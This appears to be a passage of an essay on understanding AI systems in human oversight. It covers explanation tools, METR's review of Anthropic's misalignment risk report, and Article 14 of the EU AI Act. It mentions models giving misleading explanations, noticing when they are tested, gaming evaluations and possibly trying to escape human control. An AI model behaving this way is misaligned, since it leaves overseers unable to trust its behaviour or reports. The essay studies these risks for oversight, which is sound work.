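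Priya would do better to change only the postcode on an application and run it again. Karvonen and colleagues relied on this kind of check. A Claude model suggested most of the edits, but the researchers judged each edit by counting how often the behaviour changed, so they didn't have to trust Claude's opinion. Priya would still have to think of changing the postcode, or recognise that it was worth doing if the assistant suggested it.

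Some researchers argue that tools which read a model's internal activity are useful mainly for suggesting explanations of its behaviour that people can then test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. These cases therefore don't show that the tools have suggested anything surprising, though they may one day.

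An explanation may also persuade people without informing them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model may give a coherent but misleading account of its decision because it is making things up, reflecting a bias or trying to please the user. The model may explain the same decision differently when asked again. Hong and Roth reply that an explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. That defence is fair, but it applies only to explanations that have improved somebody's predictions.

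Overseers don't avoid the problem by reading the reasoning that many models now write out before answering. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a test in which people see one step of such a text and must pick, from four earlier steps, the one whose removal would change it. A person may follow every sentence and still choose wrongly, because the steps that seem to support a conclusion may not be the ones that led the model to it. An overseer could take this test before relying on a model's written reasoning.

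### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. Its reasons for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely include experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. Very little of this reasoning requires anyone to understand why a model gave a particular answer.

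The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may have caught mistakes that people missed, but Anthropic's models could share a blind spot, so it is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

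Parents can leave the car keys within a toddler's reach because she can't drive, without knowing what she would do if she could. This reason is good for now and doesn't require understanding her, but it weakens as she grows. According to METR, most of the current assurance about Anthropic's models similarly rests on what the models can't do.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They therefore judged Anthropic's argument about its models without studying the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

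In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and doubted that the behavioural tests were sensitive enough, because models may notice when someone is testing them. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the tests.

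If researchers could tell that a model behaved well because it had noticed it was being tested, they would know not to rely on its good behaviour elsewhere. But nobody has yet been able to check whether the tools for explaining model behaviour are accurate on this kind of question.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including those that banks use to decide who can borrow money. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to provide these systems in a way that enables human overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system". Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

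These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The original proposal said that overseers should "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, according to *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021). Lawmakers replaced "fully" with "properly" and added "relevant". The new wording is more realistic. Priya may need to know that the bank's system has seen few applications from seasonal workers and often misjudges them, but she doesn't need to know how it combines all forty of its factors. Even under the draft, overseers needed to understand only what a system can and can't do, which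 is much less than understanding the reasons for every output, as DeepMind's imaginary overseer would.

Article 14 doesn't specify whether overseers may depend on tools for this understanding, but its wording clearly implies that they will use tools to interpret a system's output, which they should do "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". It would be strange to allow Priya an assistant for interpreting the nurse's score but not for learning the limits of the system that produced it. On the most natural reading, then, understanding that depends on a tool can satisfy Article 14.

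But Priya herself has to understand the system, because the European Commission's text says that "natural persons" must be able to. It isn't enough for Priya and her assistant to have a correct explanation between them. The other requirements support this reading too, since someone who can only read explanations aloud can't know when to press the stop button.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on a system's output automatically. The Article applies this warning to the high-risk system and doesn't mention tools that explain the system. But the warning would achieve little if Priya questioned every score and then endorsed her assistant's explanation as automatically as Otto endorses his notebook.

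The Article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If both rely on the same AI tool to explain the match, they could easily make the same mistake. The rule would work better if at least one of them compared the photographs without the tool.

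A supplier could give overseers everything they need to understand a system without any of them learning to understand it. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that effective oversight is hard to define.

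The bank could test Priya much as an examiner could test Daniel. It could give her twenty past applications, with five of the assistant's explanations replaced by plausible false ones, and ask which explanations she doubted. It could also ask her to predict how each score would change if, for example, the applicant had the same income but a different postcode, then run the altered applications through the system to check her predictions.
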